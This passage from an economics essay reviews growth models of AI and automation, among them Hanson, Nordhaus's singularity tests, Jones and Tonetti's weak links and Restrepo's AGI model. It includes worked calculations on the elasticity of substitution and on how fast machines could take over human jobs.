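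Lagarda Cuevas (2017), in *Essays on two contemporary topics through an intergenerational lens*, also uses a two-generation model, but with two goods, only one of which robots can fully produce. Moderately productive robots may make later generations worse off. But if robots become productive enough for firms to abandon the older technology, the good that still needs people becomes expensive. That raises wages and therefore savings, and the economy grows steadily, as in an AK model. He also finds that a government transfer can turn an increase in robot productivity into a lasting gain for future generations.

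### When machines build machines but people still make consumer goods

So far machines could produce everything. Suppose instead that machines can build machines without help, while food, care, entertainment and other consumer goods still need people. In Trammell and Korinek's version, a fraction s of the machines builds more machines and the rest works alongside people:

K' = s × A × K − d × K

C = ((1 − s) × K)^β × H^(1−β)

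The stock of machines grows at s × A − d, as before. Consumption grows at only β times that rate, because producing it also takes people, whose number is fixed. Trammell and Korinek give the growth rate of consumption as β × s × A, which leaves out wear. If a machine can build one machine a year, a quarter of the machines are used to build machines, wear is 5% a year and β is 1/3, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year and consumption by 6.7%. The stock of machines then doubles about every three and a half years and consumption about every ten (own calculation).

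With these figures, machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods by 13.3% a year. Hanson had to take the falling price of hardware from the data, but in this model the price falls because machines can multiply and people do not. The low price also means that machine-building makes up only a tenth of the value of output, despite its fast growth. Weighted by value, the two sectors together grow by about 8% a year (own calculation).

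How much consumers gain depends on σ in the consumer sector. It is 1 here, so people there keep a constant share of income. If it were below 1, consumption could not keep growing faster than people's own abilities improved, however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek compare the model with the trend of recent decades, in which manufacturing has come to rely more on capital while consumer services still need many workers. They then set the model aside because the constant labour share depends on σ being exactly 1. They also report little evidence so far, in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, of an explosion driven by capital goods.

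All of this rests on the strong assumption that machines can build machines unaided. Mookherjee and Ray, whose model Trammell and Korinek simplify in the earlier edition, work out what that assumption requires. In their model, a separate production process makes robots using capital and labour. Robots are perfect substitutes for people in making final goods, but in making robots, one robot replaces only a fraction D of a person.

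Suppose that one person with all the capital they can use makes enough robots to do the work of three people. A robot in the same job makes 3 × D robots. If D is 0.5, each robot makes 1.5 robots, so robots can multiply without people. If D is 0.3, each makes only 0.9, so nobody would use robots to build robots. People then have to build them all, and 1,000 people can provide at most the work of 3,000 (own calculation). That would triple the labour available for final goods, but growth stops once everyone is building robots and has all the capital they can use.

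Mookherjee and Ray call the requirement that a robot yield more than one robot the "von Neumann singularity condition". When it holds, the economy eventually grows like an AK economy, at a rate proportional to saving. In Hanson's model and the equipment-robot split, owners turn general output directly into machine workers, so the question does not arise. This simplification is harmless if machines can do every job equally well. But if robot-making is among the last jobs that machines learn, robots could be common in the rest of the economy for a long time before AK growth begins. How quickly real machines can reproduce is an empirical question.

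### What is missing compared with Hanson's model

In the model with the equipment-robot split, as in Hanson's, owners build machine workers once a worker's output justifies the price, and the human share of income falls to zero afterwards. The size of the increase in growth is less certain and depends on which parts of Hanson's model are left out.

Leaving out tool computers changes little. If they are counted as ordinary capital, so that β is 0.52 in Hanson's example, growth is 2.9% without machine workers and 42% with them, instead of 4.3% and 45% (own calculation). In the one-stock model, equipment raises the demand for labour instead of tool computers doing so.

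Pricing hardware separately matters far more. In a model with one stock of capital, the modeller has to choose a single rate at which all of it gets cheaper. With Hanson's exponents and machine workers, growth is again 4.3% a year if capital doesn't get cheaper, but 120% if buildings, roads and training get cheaper as fast as processors (own calculation). Hanson gets 45% because he applies the fast price fall only to hardware.

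Growth also depends on which kind of capital improves. The earlier edition by Trammell and Korinek has a version with land in which technology raises the productivity of either the whole capital stock or only the part used as equipment. With exponents of 0.3 for equipment, 0.6 for labour and 0.1 for land, output eventually grows nine times as fast as this technology if it improves both robots and equipment, and three times as fast if it improves only equipment (own calculation).

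A single stock also leaves out the losses that owners of hardware suffer when its price falls. If θ rises in the one-stock model, existing robots improve along with new ones, so buyers have no reason to wait for a better price. In Hanson's model, a computer does not improve after it is bought, so it has to earn enough to cover its loss of value. Robots therefore become profitable too early in one-stock models with rising θ.

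The other large omission from the simpler models is decreasing returns, which Hanson's model includes. Without decreasing returns, growth accelerates as technology improves, and the saving rate affects long-run growth, which it does not in Hanson's model. In the additive model with A = 0.5 and 5% wear, raising the saving rate from 20% to 40% raises long-run growth from 5% to 15% a year (own calculation).

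## How easily hardware replaces human labour

The linear models let machines do everything that people do, and a Cobb-Douglas function fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1. To study other values, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which works with any σ:

Y = A × [a × K^r + (1 − a) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K here stands for hardware alone, and a is the weight on hardware, a number between 0 and 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is infinite, r equals 1 and output is a weighted sum of hardware and labour.

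Suppose A = 1, the weights are equal, and the economy starts with one unit of hardware and one unit of labour. It then produces one unit of output whatever σ is, and each input earns half of it. Now multiply the hardware by 1,000 and leave labour unchanged (own calculation):

| σ | Output | Hardware's share of income | Output from one more unit of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.000002 |
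| 1 | 32 | 50% | 0.016 |
| 2 | 266 | 97% | 0.26 |
| Infinite | 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 |

The same hardware doubles output in one economy and multiplies it by 500 in another.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

If the yearly cost of hardware halves relative to wages, buyers with σ = 0.5 use 41% more hardware per worker, so their spending on hardware falls relative to their spending on labour. With σ = 2, they use four times as much hardware per worker, and their spending on it doubles relative to labour. Economists call hardware and labour gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

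When hardware and human labour are gross complements (σ below 1), output in the example has a ceiling. The ceiling is 1.35 times the starting level at σ = 0.3, twice the starting level at σ = 0.5 and 512 times at σ = 0.9 (own calculation). An economy with σ slightly below 1 could therefore grow for a very long time before a shortage of people stopped it.

If the elasticity of substitution between hardware and labour (σ) is exactly 1, output has no ceiling, but the return on extra hardware falls towards zero. If σ is above 1, the return falls only as far as a floor, which is 0.25 at σ = 2 and 0.03 at σ = 1.25. As in the linear models, adding hardware can sustain growth only if the saved part of that return exceeds wear. With 20% saving and 5% wear, σ = 2 is on the borderline and σ = 1.25 falls far short (own calculation). A σ above 1 is therefore necessary for this kind of growth, but may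 not be enough.

### Nordhaus's model

The Yale economist William Nordhaus built a growth model around this dividing line. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, divides inputs into information capital, meaning computers, software and the like, and everything else, which he treats as labour. People save a constant fraction of output, and information capital improves at a constant rate, h. If v is capital's share of income, output grows at

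g_Y = v × (h + g_K) + (1 − v) × g_H

Long-run growth depends on v, and σ determines how v changes over time. If σ is below 1, v falls towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce, however quickly computers improve. If σ is 1, v and the growth rate stay constant. With v at one-third and h at 10%, output per person would grow by 5% a year (own calculation).

If σ is above 1, v rises towards 1, and output becomes proportional to information capital, counted in units of constant quality. The growth rate is then

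g_Y = h + s × Y/K − d

Y/K rises as machines improve, so growth accelerates without limit, as it does in the linear models when A rises.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, σ = 1.25, and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth changes little for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The improvement makes a σ of 1.25 sufficient for this take-off, because at 10% a year it raises the minimum return on hardware eightfold in 21 years (own calculation). If information capital improves more slowly, the take-off comes much later.

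He also considered substitution by consumers, who might spend a growing share of their income on goods that technology makes cheap. This could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so it could not cause a singularity. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, goods with falling prices on the whole lost a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

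### Six tests

Nordhaus considered a singularity reached once economic growth exceeds 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes 80%. He then checked American data for six signs that the economy was on such a path.

The first sign is the value of σ. For American businesses from 1948 to 2014, he estimated 1.08 on the assumption that new technology favours neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. For computers, he instead compared the fall in their price with the change in their share of the capital stock, which gave 1.33 for 1965–89 but 0.60 for 2000–15, while software stayed above 1. These last figures measure whether firms bought computers instead of other capital, such as buildings or vehicles, and are weak evidence of whether computers replaced workers. He called the result ambiguous.

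Accelerating productivity would be the most direct sign. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of inputs do not explain. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so this sign was absent.

The result for capital's share of income was positive. The share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, although Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise. At that pace, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

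If information capital were coming to dominate the economy, the capital stock should also grow faster than output. Software and computers did, but they were too small a part of the total to matter. Private capital as a whole shrank relative to output by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990 and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012.

Information capital should also make up a growing share of all capital. It did, but the growth was again slow. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012. Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% to 4.5% by 1990, then fell to 3.7%. If their combined share kept growing at its average rate, it would take nearly 140 years to reach 80% (own calculation). Nordhaus estimated that it would take more than a century.

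Nordhaus's last test dealt with an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of Silicon Valley's productivity growth. If statisticians underestimate how fast computers improve, industries that use computers should appear to get ever more output from the same inputs. Between 1987 and 2014, only the computer and electronics industry had very fast productivity growth, about 8% a year, and even there it slowed after 2000. Nordhaus found no general acceleration in other industries.

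With three negative results, one ambiguous and two weakly positive, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

### What the tests could have detected

In a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson wrote that the first version of Nordhaus's paper set a good standard for future work. But he pointed out that other economic models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

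This matters in his own model, where output grows at a steady rate, and tool computers earn a constant 2% of it, until the first machine worker is worth buying. The switch to machine workers therefore cannot be predicted from productivity growth or capital's share of income. The cost of a machine worker relative to the wage does change beforehand, but Nordhaus did not test it. His results are therefore good evidence that a gradual takeover by information capital was not far advanced by about 2015, but weak evidence about an economy in which machines replace people only after crossing some threshold of ability or cost.

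### More recent data

Some of these indicators have since changed. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report that making and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017. They also report that capital intensity and the share of income going to software-related assets are rising. Nordhaus had found no acceleration in productivity, so the newer data look more favourable to his singularity on that test. He warned, however, that productivity can accelerate for many other reasons.

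The gains are also concentrated in industries that produce software, which make up about 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity. Relative to their size, they contributed about ten times as much as the rest of the nonfarm economy (own calculation). A takeover of the kind Nordhaus modelled would have to spread to the firms that use software.

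Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking that spread by watching AI capital's share of income together with the cost of using that capital. If the cost halves relative to wages, the ratio of AI capital's income to labour's rises by 19% when σ is 1.25 and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5 (own calculation). The direction of the change would show whether σ is above or below 1.

AI capital's share of income is hard to measure. A company that buys its own servers adds to its capital, but one that rents the same computing power from a cloud provider usually records the fee as an ordinary running cost. The income then appears in the provider's industry, and the customer seems to use less AI capital than it does. A few companies that build the most advanced models also do most of the investing, so an estimate of σ from national or industry data may mainly describe those companies.

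Firms must also reorganise their work before they benefit from AI, so early data understate how far they will eventually substitute AI for labour. The draft's price index for AI services suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Its estimates of substitution are more modest, which is consistent with firms not yet having invested enough in reorganising.

### How economists estimate σ

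For capital as a whole there are thousands of estimates. A common method assumes that each input earns its marginal product, in which case the CES function implies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / yearly cost of capital)

where K is all capital. If wages are 10% higher relative to the cost of capital in one industry than in another, and firms there use 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5. The equation gives the wrong answer if technology also happens to favour capital or labour, because firms then change their mix of inputs for a reason other than price. This is why Nordhaus's estimate moved from one side of 1 to the other when he allowed for such a bias. Other researchers fit the production function directly, or estimate it together with the equations for what each input earns.

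Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour vary widely. Among the studies Nordhaus reviewed, one found about 1.25 in worldwide data and another found 0.7 in American manufacturing. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, close enough to 1, the value the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, to make that function look reasonable.

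They argue that much of this is publication bias. Imprecise studies should overestimate σ about as often as they underestimate it. But if researchers prefer to report positive and statistically significant results, an imprecise estimate has to be large to be published, so large estimates will tend to have large margins of error. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it lowered the average to 0.5.

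The estimate fell to 0.3 when they gave more weight to the methods they considered best, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. This last step depends most on their preference for comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, and for studies that use what capital earns as well as what labour earns. They admit that best practice is partly a matter of judgement, but even the average of 0.5 is well below 1.

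None of this measures AI directly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that economy-wide capital includes too many kinds of equipment for its elasticity to be informative about AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, found no direct estimates for AI in Latin America, so it tried values from 0.8 to 1.6. In the example at the start, output rises to 8 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.8 and to about 190 times with an elasticity of 1.6 (own calculation).

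### Would σ stay low?

Low estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, suggest a simple argument against explosive growth. Hardware is a kind of capital, and capital and labour are gross complements, so adding hardware alone cannot keep output growing.

The measurement of σ is the strongest part of this argument. Nordhaus's estimates are consistent with a σ slightly above 1, but those of Gechert and colleagues are not, if one accepts their corrections. Trammell and Korinek, who expect transformative AI to bring rapid growth, agree that σ is at most 1 today. For them the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

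Estimates of σ for capital in general may not apply to hardware that can do people's work. They come from decades in which capital meant vehicles, buildings, machine tools and office computers, and almost all of it needed people to operate it. A low estimate of σ is evidence that an extra truck is of little use without a driver, but it is weak evidence about a truck that drives itself.

σ for ordinary equipment may even stay low after machine workers arrive. Take the economy with σ = 0.5, where 1,000 units of hardware only doubled output, and suppose that half of those units could each do a person's job. There would then be about 500 workers using 500 units of equipment, and output would be 500 instead of 2 (own calculation). Labour would limit output as much as before, but the economy could now build labour. An economist who had measured σ at 0.5 beforehand would have been right about equipment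 and would still have missed the growth to come.

The elasticity σ can also change without any new invention. In the model by Trammell and Korinek that splits one stock of capital between equipment and robots, σ is 1 until robots are worth building and infinite at the margin afterwards, a change that could not be predicted from earlier data.

This reply shows that low estimates don't rule out explosive growth, but it depends on the assumption that matters most, that machines will be able to do the work. Sceptics can point out that inventors automated many jobs during the decades the estimates cover, and σ still came out low. This is a good reason to doubt that partial automation would push σ above 1. It is a weaker reason to doubt that machines able to do nearly everything would, because past machines always left plenty of work that only people could do.

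Nordhaus accepted that such machines would differ from earlier inventions. He wrote that cutting the number of pilots in an aircraft from two to one doubles labour productivity, while cutting it from one to none makes productivity infinite. But a singularity would require AI to take over all human activities, including treating patients and reading bedtime stories to children, and he thought theory alone could not settle whether AI would do so.

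Those who expect explosive growth also extrapolate. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes the schedule on which AI automates cognitive work as an input, and acknowledges that this schedule is the largest real-world uncertainty. It adds that σ may not be stable.

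That instability arises partly because substitution depends on how firms organise work as well as on what machines can do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that the same technology may replace workers in one firm and help them in another, depending on how each firm divides jobs into tasks.

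## Automation one job at a time

Hanson's simplest model assumes a distinction between tool computers and machine workers. His second model drops that distinction and divides work into many jobs. Hardware competes with people within each job, but doing one job better raises the value of all the others.

Take a made-up economy of 1,000 people and ten jobs. Output is the product of the amounts of work in the ten jobs, each raised to the power 0.1. With 100 people in each job, output is 100 and the wage is 0.10. Now machines take over some of the jobs, doing the work of 1,000 people in each, and the people who lose those jobs spread themselves over the rest (own calculation):

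| Jobs that machines do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 138 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 574 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

The first machine displaces 100 people but raises the wage by a quarter, because its large output makes the other nine jobs more valuable. By the last row, everyone has crowded into a single job, which cancels the gain. The gain also depends on the machines being much more productive than the people they replace. If the first machine only matched the output of the 100 people it replaced, the wage would fall by about 1%.

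*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides for a talk at Stanford, applies this reasoning to radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks.

### The border between human and machine jobs

Hanson arranges jobs along a line from 0 to 1. In job j, one person does as much as a(j) units of hardware, and the jobs run from the smallest human advantage to the largest. If h(j) people and m(j) units of hardware work in job j, the work they do is

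f(j) = a(j) × h(j) + m(j)

Output is again Cobb-Douglas, written here in logarithms so that products become sums:

ln Y = ln A + β × ln K + ρ × (average of ln f(j) over all jobs)

ρ is the exponent on all jobs together. M now stands for all hardware, since whether a computer counts as a tool or a worker depends only on which job it does.

Machines take the jobs where the human advantage is small. Call the border job b, so that machines do every job below b and people do every job above it. Owners move hardware between jobs until it earns the same everywhere, which spreads it evenly over the machine jobs, and people spread evenly over theirs. A unit of hardware then earns ρbY/M and a person earns ρ(1 − b)Y/H. In the border job an employer could use either, so a person there must earn exactly a(b) times as much as a unit of hardware:

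ρ(1 − b)Y/H = a(b) × ρbY/M

Cancelling ρ and Y gives

M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

If machines do a quarter of the jobs and a person in the border job is worth 20 units of hardware, the economy has 6.7 units of hardware per person.

The growth formula is nearly the same as before, except that the exponents now change as the border moves. Labour's exponent is α = ρ(1 − b) and hardware's is γ = ρb. Writing b' for the share of all jobs that passes to machines each year,

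g_Y = (g_A + α × g_H − γ × g_P + ρ × b') / (1 − β − γ)

The last term in the numerator accounts for the extra hardware that owners buy to fill newly automated jobs. Hanson's printed equation also subtracts (α + γ) times the growth rate of a(b), but this does not follow from his assumptions (own calculation). At the border, a person and the equivalent hardware cost the same, so moving the border does not immediately change output. Output rises afterwards, as the job gets cheaper at the same rate as hardware.

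With the exponents from his simplest model (β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.27) and a border that stays still, growth would be as follows (own calculation):

| Share of jobs that machines do | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 100% | 45% |

The growth rates at the two ends of the table match those of the simplest model, but growth now rises gradually between them instead of jumping suddenly. It rises faster as more jobs are automated, so automating the last quarter of jobs adds more to growth than automating the first half.

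### From a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years

Hanson gives an example of how quickly the border could move. He supposes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job 75% of the way along the line as in the job 25% of the way along, that the hardware price halves every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. Under these assumptions, the share of jobs done by machines rises from 25% to 75% in four years.

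This is easy to check. The wage, αY/H, must equal a(b) times what a unit of hardware must earn, (I − g_P) × P. Between the two dates α falls to a third of its former value and a(b) triples, so output per person must rise ninefold relative to the hardware price. The price falls by a factor of four over the four years, so output per person must grow by a factor of 2.25, or 22% a year.

The 22% is an assumption, though the growth formula gives a somewhat higher average with the exponents above (own calculation). As in the simplest model, rising interest rates would make the transition slower than the formula implies. The transition also needs 27 times as much hardware per person after four years (own calculation).

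Slower growth would not delay the transition much, however. The spread of human advantage matters more, and Hanson offers no evidence for his factor of three. Keeping his other assumptions, the time machines need to go from 25% to 75% of jobs is (own calculation):

| Human advantage at 75%, relative to 25% | If output per person grows 22% a year | If it grows 2.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years | 6 years |
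| 10 times | 6 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 21 years |

### When every task is essential

Hanson combines jobs in a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1), so no single job can stop growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) consider tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. They conclude that hard-to-automate tasks may then limit growth no matter how well machines do the rest, but that growth could still explode if machines took over all production and all research.

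In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on that model and call such tasks weak links. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, total output is limited as long as the output of any task is limited. In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert.

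The effect can be very strong. Suppose that tasks with a share s of GDP become unlimited and free while everything else stays as it was. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. The second figure assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work now do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48% (own calculation).

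Moving people onto the remaining tasks also keeps growth going in these models. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, labour becomes more productive at the rate x/(1 − σ), because the same number of people are spread over fewer tasks. A steady rate of automation therefore gives steady growth, even though people are always needed.

### What the American data show

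Jones and Tonetti use this relationship to work out how fast machines have improved at the tasks they do. Their official productivity data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

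Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year in private business. With σ = 0.3, automation accounts for 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4%, which leaves about −0.1% for people's own improvement and all other sources. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, and the difference must come from machines. Because machines received 35% of income, their productivity at the tasks they do must have grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. This estimate is a minimum, because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task.

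The gap is at least 3 points in every sector. It depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates:

| Sector | Human tasks taken over per year | Minimum gap in productivity growth | Minimum gap if the takeover was half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 0.7 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 1.4 |
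| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 2.2 |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 points | −1.0 |

If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap for the whole economy would almost disappear. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair.

They also calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. This is because the improving machines would have been confined to a part of the economy that mattered less and less.

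The choice of σ = 0.3 follows the best-practice estimate by Gechert and colleagues. That estimate is for capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be even lower, since firms can also respond to prices by giving whole tasks to machines. They also note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, as it would if σ were below 1.

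### How slowly growth speeds up

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to simulate the future. Part of output is spent on finding new ideas, which improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This loop speeds up growth, although the least productive tasks, called weak links, slow it down.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
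|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The 9.5-point gap in the computer-industry case applies to the machines that factories use to make computers and electronics, not to the computers themselves. It is far smaller than the 35% annual fall in computer prices that Hanson assumed.

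These numbers are still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and found a gap of at least 5 points, with income 19% above trend by 2060 in their main case. By May, Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere". The slow scenario has barely changed, with growth still between 2% and 3% for decades.

Growth eventually becomes fast even in the slow scenario. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth per person approaches Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation feed back on each other. With n = 1% and the paper's value of 0.95 for Φ, that is 19% a year. This figure means little as a forecast because it is so sensitive to Φ: it would be 9% with Φ at 0.90 and 49% with Φ at 0.98 (own calculation). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes instead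 of settling at a steady rate. Φ was above 1 in the January version, so lowering σ was enough to change the long-run result from an explosion to very fast but steady growth.

### When machines can do every bottleneck task

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, begins at the other end and asks where the economy settles once machines are able to do everything. His description of a single task is the same as Hanson's. One person does the work of a(j) units of compute, so the amount of work in task j is

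X(j) = H(j) + M(j)/a(j)

Output can be any function of these amounts that has constant returns to scale and no increasing returns to any one task.

He assumes that a(j) eventually becomes finite for every task and settles at some positive value. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence, which means there is a known way to do any human work with compute, however much it takes. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

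Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of the task done, or its marginal value, also does. Otherwise it is supplementary. His examples of likely bottlenecks include food, energy, logistics, science and national security. For supplementary work he suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

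Under this definition, every task in a constant-elasticity function is a bottleneck for any finite σ, even one well above 1, because the marginal value of a task done in a fixed amount rises without limit as output grows (own calculation). A task can be supplementary only if people stop valuing it more as they get richer.

Restrepo's first proposition is that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck tasks. If people alone kept doing one of these tasks, it would stay the same size while the compute used in the others grew. An extra unit of that task would then become ever more valuable compared with an extra unit of compute elsewhere. Since a(j) is finite, moving compute into the task would eventually add more value than leaving it where it was. People may keep working on the task too.

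Restrepo argues that a difference in size explains this apparent breach of comparative advantage, the principle that each side in a trade should specialise in what it does relatively best. When one side is much larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods. A country with almost unlimited compute and a fixed number of people is an extreme case.

The second proposition gives the production function. It is easiest to see when every task is a bottleneck:

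1. Once compute works in every task, a person in task j is worth exactly a(j) units of it, because that is how much the person frees for use elsewhere.
2. The economy can therefore add people and compute together into one pool, M + (sum of a(j) × H(j)), and divide the pool among tasks as it likes.
3. With constant returns, doubling the pool doubles the work in every task and so doubles output.

Output is then

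Y = A × (M + sum of a(j) × H(j))

where A is now the output from one unit of compute. People choose whichever of their possible tasks saves the most compute. If there is supplementary work that machines leave alone, it adds a further term, which can be no larger than the value of the compute that would replace the people doing it.

This is the additive function of the linear models, but Restrepo derives it from almost any way of combining tasks. The third proposition, that output grows as fast as compute in the long run, follows directly.

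A small example shows how much depends on the last human task. Ten people can do either of two tasks. In task 1 a person is worth one unit of hardware, and in task 2 a person is worth 100. The tasks have equal weights, and the table gives output (own calculation):

| Hardware | σ = 1, machines can do both | σ = 1, task 2 stays human | σ = 0.3, machines can do both | σ = 0.3, task 2 stays human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
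| 250 | 50 | 50 | 16 | 13 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 200 | 64 | 13 |
| 64,000 | 3,250 | 800 | 827 | 13 |

Hardware grows sixteenfold between the last two rows. If machines can do both tasks, output grows thirteenfold whatever σ is. If only humans can do task 2, output grows fourfold with σ = 1 and not at all with σ = 0.3.

### What the disagreement is about

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference between the two camps' forecasts largely to weak links. But although Jones and Tonetti reach different conclusions from Restrepo, all three think that human tasks hold output back until machines can do them. When Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every task, output in their model also becomes proportional to capital, and growth explodes because that capital keeps improving.

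Restrepo's propositions describe the long-run limit and give no dates, so they are consistent with a transition of ten years or three centuries. Jones and Tonetti's simulations mostly cover the transition and allow for three limits, in which machines eventually do all tasks, all but a vanishing share, or all but 3%. In the private-business case, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years, so growth statistics from this century might never show whether some tasks will always need people.

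The timing is disputed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, which is correct in the sense shown in the table above. It also notes that the data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

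The rest of the argument is a forecast by Bayesian Investor, who expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around the end of this decade. The forecast rests largely on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive benchmarks, and on the claim that the pattern extends to physical work. I expect economists to doubt that claim most, and the post supports it mainly with early results on robot dexterity. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held a driverless car race in 2005.

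### A confused night in dementia care

Jones and Tonetti write that people will probably keep doing some jobs, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, for at least several more decades. This example is a good test of automation because the work is physical, unpredictable and personal.

Restrepo would treat it as a task with a very high a(j). He imagines a therapist with superhuman skill who is always available and never tires, and doubts that many patients would insist on a human instead. He argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. This is persuasive when the human touch is a means to something else, such as calming the patient. But if the family wants a person to be there, compute cannot supply one, and Restrepo's first assumption fails for that task.

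The effect on growth depends on how care combines with everything else. In Hanson's simplest model, giving human-only jobs an exponent of 0.05 cuts growth from 45% to 31%. In Jones and Tonetti's version where 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, their assumed rate of human improvement, and labour receives all income.

The second outcome requires people to want ever more from those tasks as they get richer. That seems doubtful for night care, since a patient can use only so many companions. If families stop paying more once every patient has one, care is supplementary in Restrepo's formal sense, and the economy can grow without it expanding. Care can be supplementary even if society badly needs a fixed amount of it and its absence would be a disaster, because the definition depends on whether a task has to grow.

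Suppose that machines can do night care at some price, that a person's advantage over them is ten times larger there than in the jobs they are taking over now, and that wages rise by 2% a year. Machines would take over night care about 6 years later than those jobs if their cost fell as fast as Hanson's hardware, 20 years later if they improved as they have in the computer industry, and 41 years later if they improved as they have in private business generally (own calculation). With a thousandfold advantage, each delay would be three times as long. A care robot needs processors, whose cost has fallen at something like the fastest of these rates, but it also needs arms, batteries and a body that can safely lift a frightened person.

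## What hardware costs and how fast it gets cheaper

How soon machines take over night care, or any other job, depends on how fast they get cheaper. "Cheaper" could refer to the price of a chip, of computation, of a model's output or of an hour of work, and in 2026 these prices moved in different directions.

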